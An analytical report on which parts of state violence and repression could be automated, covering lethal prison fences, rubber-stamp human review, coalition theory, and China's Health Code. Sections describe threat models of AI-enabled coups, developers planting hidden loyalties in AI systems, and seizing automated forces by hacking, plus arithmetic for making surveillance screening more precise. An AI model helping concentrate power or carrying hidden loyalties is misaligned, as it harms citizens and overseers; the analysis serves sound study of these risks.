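# Could AI run executions, surveillance and repression? Which forms of state violence are most and least likely to be automated

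## The tasks that make up state violence, and what it means to automate them

State violence is force, or the credible threat of it, that a government or someone acting for it uses against people, lawfully or not. Examples include a police officer handcuffing a burglar and a soldier firing into a crowd. Repression is narrower, covering only the coercion a state uses to stop people from opposing those in power. For both, governments have relied on enforcers, the soldiers, police officers, prison guards and executioners who carry out orders. Machines already do some of this work, and artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of tasks that a government might hand over to them. How much could be automated depends on the task. A secret police force or a prison service does several different things, and a machine that is good at one may be useless at another.

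The work divides roughly into six stages:

1. Finding people. Someone has to learn who is where and what they are doing, through patrols, informers, cameras or intercepted messages.
2. Choosing whom to act against. Most of the people whom a state can see are of no interest to it, so someone picks out the suspects.
3. Deciding the penalty. A judge may do this after a trial, or an officer may do it on the spot.
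4. Seizing and holding the person.
5. Applying force or killing.
6. Answering for it afterwards, before an inquest, a court, a newspaper or the next government.

Armies divide up an air strike in a similar way. The Conversation describes a sequence of finding, fixing (pinning down a location), tracking and targeting. The sequence has no step for deciding a penalty, because a strike has only one. Policing and punishment do include that step, as well as the difficult task of holding someone who is still alive. The stages can run together. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint who shoots at a fleeing car completes the first five stages in a few seconds. They are still worth distinguishing, because a state can automate one and leave the rest to people.

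### Remote-operated, automatic and AI-decided

People use "automated" for at least three different arrangements. The first is remote operation, in which a person controls force from a distance but still decides each use of it. A rifle that fires when someone in another room presses a button is remote-operated, but it isn't automated in the sense that matters here, because someone still chooses to fire. Idaho explored a remote-operated firing squad without result, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho will soon turn to firing squad executions*. Distance can still change how enforcers are controlled. A commenter on an essay at the political science blog Duck of Minerva imagined riot-control robots whose unarmed operators sit in a few buildings, with digital records of what each operator does and a handful of armed loyalists to manage them. The enforcers in this scenario are fewer and easier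 to supervise, but they could still refuse.

Automatic devices, which act on a fixed trigger without judging the case, are much older than computers. English landowners once guarded their woods with spring guns, which fired when a trespasser stepped on a wire. East Germany had some 60,000 automatic firing devices along its border with West Germany and had removed them by the end of 1984. Chronik der Mauer, a history of the Berlin Wall, attributes the removal to a United Nations weapons convention that had come into force for East Germany a year earlier.

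An act is AI-decided when a trained or rule-based system chooses its target, timing or severity and no person effectively reviews the choice. Even a simple program that stops someone's benefits by applying written rules to their file counts if nobody reviews the result. Such a system uses information about people to treat some differently from others, unlike an automatic device such as a spring gun, which fires at anyone who triggers it.

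### A fence that kills without deciding anything

The lethal prison fence suggests that killing can be automated without AI. *Lethal Electrified Fences*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines it as a high-voltage fence for "the lethal infliction of injury" on escaping prisoners. Guards switched on California's first at Calipatria State Prison on 8 November 1993, according to Prison Legal News' *California DOC Starts Use of Electric Fence*. It stood 13 feet high between two 12-foot fences topped with razor wire. It carried 4,000 volts and 650 milliamperes, and about 70 milliamperes is enough to kill a person.

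*California Electrified Fences* (Hoffmann, Straughn and colleagues, 1996) describes a lethal fence made of 15 to 18 horizontal steel wires on insulators. The lowest wire is about 13 inches off the ground, above a concrete beam, so that nobody can crawl underneath. Steel rings hang on the lower wires. If a prisoner pries two wires apart, a ring touches its neighbour and sets off an alarm, which is radioed to a vehicle that patrols the perimeter day and night. Some federal prisons have a two-stage version, in which the first touch gives a painful shock and the second kills. A spokesperson for the federal Bureau of Prisons told Quartz that "more than seven" of its prisons had such fences but would not give the exact number. *Lethal Prison Electric Fences May Violate International Law* (Clarke) reports that California installed electric fences at 25 of its 33 state prisons. The state's prison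 department, CDCR (2025), still listed one around Kern Valley State Prison in a March 2025 news release.

California built the fences mainly to save on guards' wages. Escapes from its prisons had already fallen from 441 in 1972 to 72 in 1991, before the first fence existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Prison Prepares to Turn On Death Fence*. At Calipatria, the fence left guards in only two of the twelve gun towers, and officials hoped that 19 fences would save $42 million a year, or about $2.2 million per prison. Hoffmann and colleagues put the actual average annual saving at $1.5 million per prison, about a third less than officials had hoped. Since a fence cost roughly $1.5 million to build, it still paid for itself in about a year.

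The warden, K.W. Prunty, thought the electrified fence had changed nothing but the payroll: "We already had a lethal perimeter." Guards had long been allowed to shoot anyone who touched a perimeter fence, but the same policy let them fire a warning shot, or hold their fire if the prisoner had collapsed or given up. An electrified fence can do neither. The guards' union made this complaint at the time, when its members' jobs were at stake, but the California Supreme Court, which had no such interest, had said much the same two decades earlier. A homeowner had wired a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face. He argued that he could lawfully have fired the shot himself had he been there. Burke (1974), writing for a unanimous court in *People v. Ceballos*, rejected the argument because a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while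 deadly mechanical devices "are without mercy or discretion". The ruling does not make the prison fences unlawful, since it was about a private citizen and California's legislature later authorised the fences by statute, but its reasoning still applies to them.

The best defence of the fence is that the prison made the judgement in advance, by arranging its grounds so that a touch nearly always means an escape attempt. The exercise yards are in the middle of the grounds, prisoners go near the perimeter only under guard, warning signs hang in two languages, and anyone who reaches the live wire has already got past another fence. An automatic device can kill without judgement at that moment only because someone has first simplified its surroundings. The simplification is imperfect. Nila Bala of R Street, a policy research group, told Quartz that prisoners could use a fence to kill themselves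 or one another. The fence would deliver the same current in those cases as in an escape.

Two deaths show how the arrangement works in practice. In June 2013 Vann Tucker, who was serving a life sentence in Arkansas, climbed the inner fence of the Varner Unit and tried to climb an insulated pole attached to the electric one. The shock threw him head first onto concrete. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *State inmate's death saddens his ex-captive* (2013) reports that an officer on his rounds found him and that he died in hospital three days later. In Thailand, according to the AFP report *Thai prisoner electrocuted during botched jailbreak*, Wiwat Aksorsom touched electrified wire on top of a prison wall just after midnight, and officials later found his body there. He was on remand over 38 methamphetamine tablets, so no court had sentenced him. Nobody chose him as a target or decided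 that he should die, and nobody needed to be awake when it happened, because the wire made choosing the person, setting the penalty and killing a single step.

People still do the work around the fence, but there is no longer a person who might hold back from using force. California's rules require a visual inspection at least once a shift, outside patrols, and someone trained to switch the current off before staff enter the strip.

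### When the human in the loop decides little

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each action before it happens. That person may decide very little, for example when approving a machine's list of names at a few seconds each. The Conversation reported that one Israeli source told reporters of spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza as a "rubber stamp", while the Israeli military says that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the first reports of seconds-long checks were probably wrong. Whatever happened in Gaza, such an arrangement is possible, and it would still formally have a human in the loop. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that this gives "a false sense of security".

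The worry rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than it deserves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects several examples. Flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In another experiment, a machine's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. The influence can also fade. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

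The strength of automation bias seems to depend heavily on who reviews the system's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

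Kahn and colleagues found a similar difference between soldiers in training and civilians. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. In rounds where a careful look would have given the right answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials. The cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often as the civilians did. They were also nearly twice as willing to change when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, which made almost no difference to the civilians. The participants were volunteers at a screen, without a commander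 waiting or a thousand names to get through, so the result is better evidence of what training can do than of what happens in a targeting cell.

A human reviewer whose judgement affects the outcome can make that outcome worse. In 1988 the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode the identification and shot the airliner down.

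*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists signs that an outsider could use to tell a real reviewer from a rubber stamp: the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's, has to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, has enough time to think, and knows that somebody will audit a sample of the agreements. These signs are better evidence than the approval rate alone, since a reviewer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 may be lazy, or the machine may be right. Reviewing this way costs money and takes time, so a government that wants speed or a particular answer has little reason to do it. If the reviewer only rubber-stamps the machine's judgement, the act is AI-decided, even if a person signed the form.

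### Five questions to ask of each task

The following five questions are this report's own way of sorting tasks, not an established scale, and the answers for a given task can conflict.

Record-based penalties, such as fines, travel bans and stopped benefits, are punishments carried out by changing an official record. Software can make the change, and nobody has to be in the same room as the person it harms. Some of these penalties ultimately depend on physical force, because an officer may eventually come to the door of someone who refuses to pay a fine.

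A task is harder to automate when it involves handling a resisting person in an unpredictable place. A prison fence avoids this problem because the prisoner comes to it, on ground the prison laid out for the purpose. Police who have to get a man out of a crowded flat can't arrange the space in advance.

Automation can save a great deal of labour where the work is sifting information. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify military targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But any estimate of the saving must account for maintenance and backup. Clarke reports that one zone of the lethal fence at a Missouri prison was out of service from May to July 2018, and that prisoners caused massive damage at the prison that May. A prison that has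 let its tower guards go still needs staff to watch any section of fence that is out of service.

An error can have very different consequences for the state and for the victim. A person whom a system wrongly flags as a threat or an offender, known as a false positive, may lose a job or a life while the agency responsible loses nothing. According to Quartz, California's prison fences electrocuted about 3,000 migrating birds in their first five years, and prison officials had to work with two wildlife agencies to reduce the deaths. Clarke thought the lawsuit most likely to succeed against the fences would be one on behalf of an endangered species.

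The state often wants a named person to be responsible. With a judge's signature on a warrant, for example, the police can point to a court. At other times, automation appeals partly because it leaves no one person responsible. If a tower guard shoots a prisoner, an inquest can call the guard, but if an electric fence kills one, responsibility could fall on the senator who sponsored the bill, the officials who ordered the fence or the electricians who put it up. The project supervisor at Calipatria told the Los Angeles Times, "If you play, you must pay," and said that such a death would not bother him.

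### Four views of where this leads

Heather Roff's Duck of Minerva essay argues that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, could free rulers from paying and pleasing the people who now carry out their violence. Sceptics answer that machines can watch a population, but subduing it still takes people on the ground. Some writers favour automating certain kinds of punishment and force because they expect machines to be more accurate or more restrained than frightened and prejudiced people. Their opponents hold that a person must decide on a punishment and carry it out, however well the machine performs.

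## The view that automation would free rulers from needing human enforcers

Writers on tyranny noticed long before robots existed that a ruler's guards are also a danger to him. Étienne de la Boétie, who wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* as a French student around 1552, observed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He thought that sentries were mostly for show, and that five or six favourites who share the plunder keep a tyrant in power. In his account, six hundred people profit under those six, and six thousand more run provinces and treasuries under the six hundred, until millions of people have some small stake in the regime. The tyrant would have no power without these helpers, because he uses some of his subjects to hold down the rest, as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood.

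The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought this was true of all governments. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so the few can rely only on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government is useful or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade his soldiers. Fear alone could not keep a tyrant in power, because he is one man and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". Any greater force that people fear from him has to come from others who obey him. Hume had no reason to consider an army of obedient machines, which would give one man a much longer reach.

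The political theorist Hannah Arendt considered this view in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the essay behind the book *On Violence*. She distinguished power, which is many people acting together, from violence, which a few people can carry out on a large scale if they have good enough tools. A government always has better weapons than its rebels, but the advantage lasts only while the army and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, arms changed hands within hours. During the 1968 student revolt in France, President de Gaulle went to his generals and won their support with concessions, because a command would not have been enough.

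Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. However, she also held that violence can destroy power but never create it, and thought that Stalin's officials gave up terror because they saw it paralysing the country. A ruler with robot soldiers might therefore kill every opponent and be left with a state in which nothing worked.

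### What a ruler pays for loyalty

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues later analysed this dependence in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001). They call the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power the winning coalition. It is drawn from the selectorate, the larger group of people who have some chance of joining it. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the coalition was the Republican Guard and Saddam's own clan. In King Leopold's Congo, it was the Force Publique, the armed men who kept the colony's wealth flowing to him. A ruler can reward supporters with public goods, such as courts and schools, which benefit everyone, or with private ones, such as bribes and protection from the law. When the coalition is small, private rewards are a more efficient way to keep its support.

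*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models a ruler's spending as pg + Wz, where p is the price of public goods, g is the amount provided, W is the number of people in the ruler's coalition, and z is the private reward each of them gets. Halving W halves the cost of giving each supporter the same private reward. The ruler can use any income left over as he likes.

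A smaller coalition is also more loyal. To topple the ruler, a rival must win over at least one supporter, but can't promise that person a lasting place in the next regime. If the coalition has W places and the selectorate has S people, the defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. With a million candidates, shrinking the coalition from 50,000 places to 2,500 cuts that chance from 5% to 0.25%, so a supporter has much more to lose by switching sides.

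Heather Roff's 2016 essay at Duck of Minerva applies this theory to autonomous weapons. Roff expects them to spread as drones did, with governments that can't develop them buying them openly or on the black market. An authoritarian government now has to give its enforcers money and status and worry about their moods. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and messages could find and attack domestic opponents without needing pay. The ruler would then no longer need the goodwill of the enforcers they replaced. Roff argues that he could also use the weapons to frighten the remaining members of the coalition into supporting him, instead of paying them.

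The argument depends heavily on that last step. In the theory, W depends on a country's political institutions, and people can belong to the coalition for reasons other than serving as enforcers. Machines could have replaced Saddam's Republican Guard, but he would still have needed his clan unless the machines could also intimidate it.

Besides saving money, automation might give dictators enforcers that are both capable and obedient. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a 2026 post by a co-author of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes what scholars of autocracy call the loyalty-competence trade-off. The general who can win a war is also the one best placed to stage a coup, so dictators often promote mediocre people and then govern badly. Some people who work for such governments already talk about the advantages of machines over people. Margarita Simonyan, the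 head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, said of its computer-generated presenters that they "don't need a salary or insurance" and that the police won't search their homes.

### From weapons to the whole state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend Roff's argument about weapons to everyone who works for a government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they consider AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots as good as human soldiers. They say such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and this spreads power among them. If machines could do all of those jobs, a leader could have them built to obey one person. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' work. The leader could even replace the supporters who helped him take power.

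Robots might also become cheap. Davidson and his colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They don't expect robots to be loyal to one leader by default, because many people would push for systems that obey the law. But the leader would push for personal loyalty, and a head of state who already commands the armed forces would have a respectable reason to ask for obedience. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority when they conflict. A government at war, or threatened with it, could also rush into using robots that nobody had properly checked.

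The same thing could happen in a single county. The American law professor Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, published by Lawfare, points out that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people than an ordinary one, so anyone seeking a local monopoly of force would have fewer officers to win over, or at the extreme none. Tokson thinks local officials might be especially tempted, since powerful American sheriffs have a long history of corruption. Replacing employees with machines would also remove people who could leak documents or describe an abuse to a reporter. Tokson's longer essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, calls the effects of today's systems subtle, so this is mainly a warning about later ones.

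### Four premises

Put as simply as possible, the argument runs:

1. Rulers need enforcers, because one person cannot coerce a country.
2. That need restrains what rulers do.
3. Machines can replace enforcers.
4. Machines will not refuse orders.

If all four claims are true, a ruler who gets the machines escapes the restraint, unless something else takes its place. All four are empirical. History supports the first so strongly that hardly anyone disputes it, but the others need evidence.

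*Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* gives two reasons to believe that needing human enforcers restrains rulers. A government that mistreats its police and soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, risks being overthrown by them or having them stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Police and soldiers can also refuse particular orders, although how often they do is a separate question.

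Winning-coalition theory makes the first of these restraints look less reassuring. A ruler who depends on a few thousand guards has good reason to treat them well, and he can do so at everyone else's expense, as Leopold did. His dependence on enforcers protects the public only to the extent that the enforcers care about the public. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent became so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson attributes this to soldiers being part of the society they govern. If he is right, automation would remove a stronger restraint in a country with a conscript army than in one whose ruler already relies on a pampered guard of relatives.

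Forecasts based on the third premise have a poor record. In 1969, Arendt quoted a prediction that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. The evidence is better now. In April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had taken an enemy position without soldiers for the first time in Ukraine's war. He also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, according to DawatMedia24's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean for the Future of Warfare?*. Much of the robots' work is haulage, and some brigades receive up to 70% of their front-line supplies that way. An unmanned machine may also be operated remotely, in which case it keeps a soldier off the battlefield but still needs a person to control it.

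Humanoid robots are further behind. In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than a hundred Chinese procurement notices, patents and research papers and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit, according to Spider's Web's *Robot-żołnierz nie musi nienawidzić. Wystarczy, że prawidłowo wykona rozkaz* (2026). One of the papers modelled people and robots storming a building together, using equipment expected in the next five to ten years. It did not explain how the robots would treat civilians or who would decide to fire. Sceptics of the whole view focus on these gaps, which matter more for repression than for war because nearly everyone the police confront is a civilian.

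The fourth premise depends on how people build the machines. Tokson contrasts an automated force with the soldiers who held their fire at South Korea's parliament in 2024, and expects that shame would not stop a machine. *Algorithmic A-Legality (2025)* objects that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because an AI system has no real feelings to bind it to a ruler and no punishment to fear. It argues that authoritarian governments will therefore find that AI develops in ways they can neither predict nor sanction. This good reason for rulers to worry is little comfort to their subjects. A rifle has no loyalty either, and it is still useful to whoever controls it. A machine that escaped a ruler's control would not necessarily be gentler with a crowd.

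Developers can also try to build models that refuse repressive orders. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Experiments can test whether a model would actually refuse. But a ruler whose model refused could look for a different one. The argument requires only that rulers can get enough obedient machines.

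### How few people would be enough

Automation could leave a ruler with far fewer people to keep loyal, even if the machines still need human operators. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a ruler replaces each of 50,000 police officers with a machine and has one operator supervise every 20 machines. That leaves 2,500 people to keep loyal. If the ruler was spending $500 million a year on the officers' pay and privileges, or $10,000 each, the same money would now give each operator $200,000. With one operator for every four machines, there would be 12,500 people to keep loyal, a quarter of the original force.

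The commenter on Roff's post, discussing riot-control robots with remote operators, makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that robots could make protests easier to put down quietly. An officer pelted with stones may shoot to protect himself, while a government can let the stones hit a robot and use less lethal force. The protesters would then have fewer deaths to rally around.

Davidson and his colleagues argue that even a partly automated army could be enough for a coup. A few battalions have sometimes succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. They therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power.

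A smaller staff also creates risks for the ruler. In the illustration, an operator who defected might bring 20 machines, while a police officer would bring one gun, so 50 operators could turn a thousand machines against the ruler. Outsiders might also seize the machines by hacking them, whereas no hacker could take over 50,000 human police officers in a night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* notes that a cyber-attack on an automated military could disable its weapons or give the attacker control of them.

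### Engineers, suppliers and officials

One objection is that rulers would still need people to build and repair the machines and to run the rest of the state. Roger Berkowitz addresses the need for builders and repairers in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He concedes that no tyrant is fully independent, but argues that maintaining a machine is a very different job from arresting and killing dissenters, and that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than secret agents can. His psychological claim sounds right, and the number of technicians needn't be large. If the force in the illustration needed one technician for every 25 machines, that would add 2,000 people, for a total of 4,500, or 9% of the original force.

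Berkowitz's answer explains why technicians might be willing to serve, but not why they would accept low pay or stay loyal. Winning-coalition theory suggests that they might do neither. Loyalty is strong when a ruler can choose supporters from a large pool, because a defector is unlikely to get a place under the next ruler. Almost any fit adult can become a police officer, but if only 4,000 people in the country could do the 2,000 technical jobs, W/S would be one half, and a technician who helped a rival would have an even chance of keeping the job. The ruler would need fewer enforcers, but they would be harder to replace.

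Schneier's co-author similarly objects that AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. One prominent AI researcher told the co-author that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and his colleagues describe such AI, which could also do the technicians' jobs, and the objection is much weaker when applied to it. Until it exists, automation would reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, but not to zero.

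A ruler who buys the machines abroad depends on the supplier, who can hold back spare parts and software updates. This gives a foreign company or government some of the leverage that the police used to have. Davidson and his colleagues also warn that developers might give an AI system a hidden loyalty to someone other than its buyer. A ruler who couldn't check for this would have to trust the manufacturer instead of his guards.

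In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a ruler who lives on taxes also needs productive citizens, and so has to provide some of the public goods that make them productive. Some of these, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt. A ruler with oil or foreign aid has less need of productive citizens. In their tests, governments with such income tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian when revolution threatened, while governments without it provided more and moved towards democracy. Roff likewise expects automated violence to work best for rulers with free resources or foreign aid. If AI came to do most of an economy's work, many more rulers would have less need of productive citizens. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that the same change would leave them with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

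Roff admits that governments also need large bureaucracies, but replies that nobody has yet seen a system of repression without fickle human beings in it. That is true, but the lack of a precedent doesn't help either side. Some governments' announced plans are better evidence. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and office work is very different from police work, but they suggest that some rulers think many of their officials can be replaced.

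Officials may resist automation that threatens them. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Police officers and soldiers who learn that a ruler plans to replace them could resist more forcefully than those bureaucrats, because they are armed and the ruler still depends on them until the machines arrive.

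## The view that machines can watch a population but not subdue it

Governments already have machines that can pick a face out of a crowd, but they still send a police officer to make the arrest. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing" because the people who do the enforcing can shirk, defect or disobey. On this view, AI makes a ruler better informed but not much less dependent on his police. In an earlier article, Lian and Jason Anastasopoulos, another political scientist, argue that machines are poor even at watching when the job is to find opponents whom nobody yet suspects.

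### Choosing a threshold

A system that predicts who is dangerous estimates probabilities, so someone has to decide how high the probability must be before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The lower the threshold, the more real opponents the police catch, but the more harmless people they also go after, which gives those people a reason to hate the government. They argue that no improvement in the technology will remove this choice.

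A ruler could have officers check each flag before anyone acts on it, but flags would then pile up and the system would lose the speed that made it attractive. How much this matters depends on how often the system produces new names. Suppose it flags 10,000 people and an officer needs a working day to check each one. Just forty officers could finish the list in a year. If 10,000 new names arrived every week, keeping up would take about 2,000 officers.

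People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They wear masks, talk in code or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour becomes less accurate. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* found this effect in an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, because frightened people write less that a model can learn from. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped, presumably because people there still say what they think.

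Officials are the other source of bad data. Local officials may hide incidents when their superiors demand stability, or exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. The companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate how well it works. A ruler might use AI to watch the officials too. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, such a system can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. But officials' opposition ended China's attempt at this, the Zero Trust system.

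### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian's most precise argument concerns the base rate, the share of a population that really has the trait a system looks for. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If "99% accurate" means that the system flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it catches 9.9 of the ten on average, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless people. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, because real threats are so rare.

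The article says that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of a single test that is wrong 1% of the time, but a government can test people more than once. Suppose it gives everyone on the first list a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, and then a third to everyone still on the list.

| Tests failed | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
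|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

A real threat is 99 times as likely as a harmless person to fail each test, so each failure multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by 99. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and reach nearly 10 to 1 after three failures. The extra tests needn't cost much, since the second covers only about 10,000 people and the third about 110. Each further test clears more harmless people but also misses some real threats. In this example, the two extra tests miss an average of 0.2 more threats and clear almost 10,000 harmless people, a trade few rulers would hesitate to make. A single, much better test would also help. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, about half of its flags would be correct.

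Better technology could therefore, in principle, avoid the flood of false alarms. But this assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails one is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the next. In practice this is often untrue. Suppose that one program flags a woman because she often phones a cousin abroad, and a second, which reads bank records, flags her because she sends the cousin money. The officer who then visits her already knows about both flags, so all three checks depend on her contact with the same cousin.

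A few such people are enough to spoil the result. If 100 of the 10,000 harmless people on the first list have a trait that sets off every test, three tests leave about 101 harmless people and 9.7 threats. The share of correct flags falls from 91% back to 9%, and further tests of the same kind would not remove those 100 people.

Tests for disloyalty are especially likely to share errors, because the police have no sure way to find out who is disloyal. If several programs are trained on past arrests to recognize threats, they will all repeat the mistakes in those arrests. They can also miss the same people, such as a plotter who leaves his phone at home and so gets past every test that depends on phones.

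### China's Health Code

China ran a mass screening system of this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic, though its purpose was to detect infection. From February 2020, the Health Code gave each user a coloured square on a phone. According to Thornton's *Grid Meets Web*, green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation and red meant two weeks of quarantine. The colour depended on what users reported about themselves, where they had been, and data that local governments added. Local governments could also change the rules, and their systems were so incompatible that people complained of needing six codes each.

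Chengdu used the code to contain a small outbreak in November 2021. According to *Epidemic history investigation*, by Li, Li and colleagues, the city flagged anyone whose phone had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-metre square as an infected person's during the previous 14 days. Within four hours it had 82,000 names, in a city that the South China Morning Post put at over 20 million people. After four rounds, it had flagged more than 450,000 people and found 27 infections among them, or about one in 17,000. If everyone flagged stayed at home for the three days that testing took, they spent a total of about 50,000 days confined for each infection found.

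The outbreak ended within three weeks. Li and colleagues accept that evidence from one city can't prove the method worked, but Chengdu had a good independent test for infection, and a secret police force has no such test for disloyalty. Medical staff swabbed the people whom the phone data had picked out. A swab detects the virus itself, so it doesn't repeat the errors in phone mast data. Those who tested negative twice got their green codes back.

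Human review of the codes was much less independent. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, describes the case of Jing, a visitor to the city of Changsha, whose code turned yellow because she had supposedly crossed paths with an infected person at a quarantine hotel. She had never been near the hotel, and the friend she was travelling with received no warning. Jing waited 50 minutes for a helpline, which could not help, and then walked to the neighbourhood office. A worker there told her, "I am sure the yellow code is not wrong", and suggested that she think about where she had been. The worker was treating the first test's result as evidence that the first test was right. When Jing came back the next morning, another worker sent her complaint to the district, and the code turned green within seconds.

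The system also needed many people. In 2020 Shenzhen recruited more than 16,000 "community data workers", who visited homes, phoned people who had missed tests and set up cameras outside the doors of those in quarantine. Elsewhere, how strictly the code was enforced depended on the person checking it. When a guard at a Changsha shopping mall turned Tao away for having a yellow code, she entered through a clothes shop at the side. Some travellers took the SIM cards out of their phones to hide their movements, according to the South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that’s become part of life in China*.

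Anastasopoulos and Lian think these constraints and errors built up the anger expressed in the "White Paper" protests of November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions, while the police continued to detain some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The Health Code probably did add to the anger, but it is hard to say how much of that came from its errors. Many protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, which an error-free code would still have enforced, and the economy was also under strain by then.

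### Known people and unknown opponents

The most notorious use of the Health Code involved no prediction. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money, and depositors began to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, many depositors' codes turned red. Some had just got off a train and could not leave the station. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the official investigation found that two local officials made the decision, three other people carried it out, and 1,317 depositors received red codes, 871 of them while outside the province.

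Anastasopoulos and Lian count this among the system's failures because it showed the public that officials could turn codes red for political convenience. As repression, though, it avoided the calibration dilemma. The officials did not have to guess who might protest because they had obtained the names of the banks' customers. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* points out that the investigation never explained how they got the names. Five people had restricted the movements of 1,317 others without arresting anyone, though they still relied on staff at stations and doors to turn people away.

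Some of the depositors' codes turned green again on the day the story spread through the national media. One of the two officials who made the decision lost his posts and the other was demoted. The National Health Commission announced that changing codes for anything but epidemic control was "absolutely forbidden" (Global Times, *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden*, 2022). Two weeks later, some depositors' codes were red again (Feng, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, 2022). The codes had kept some people away, but several thousand depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer. Police and a crowd of men in white shirts beat many of them, Thornton writes, and dozens went to hospital.

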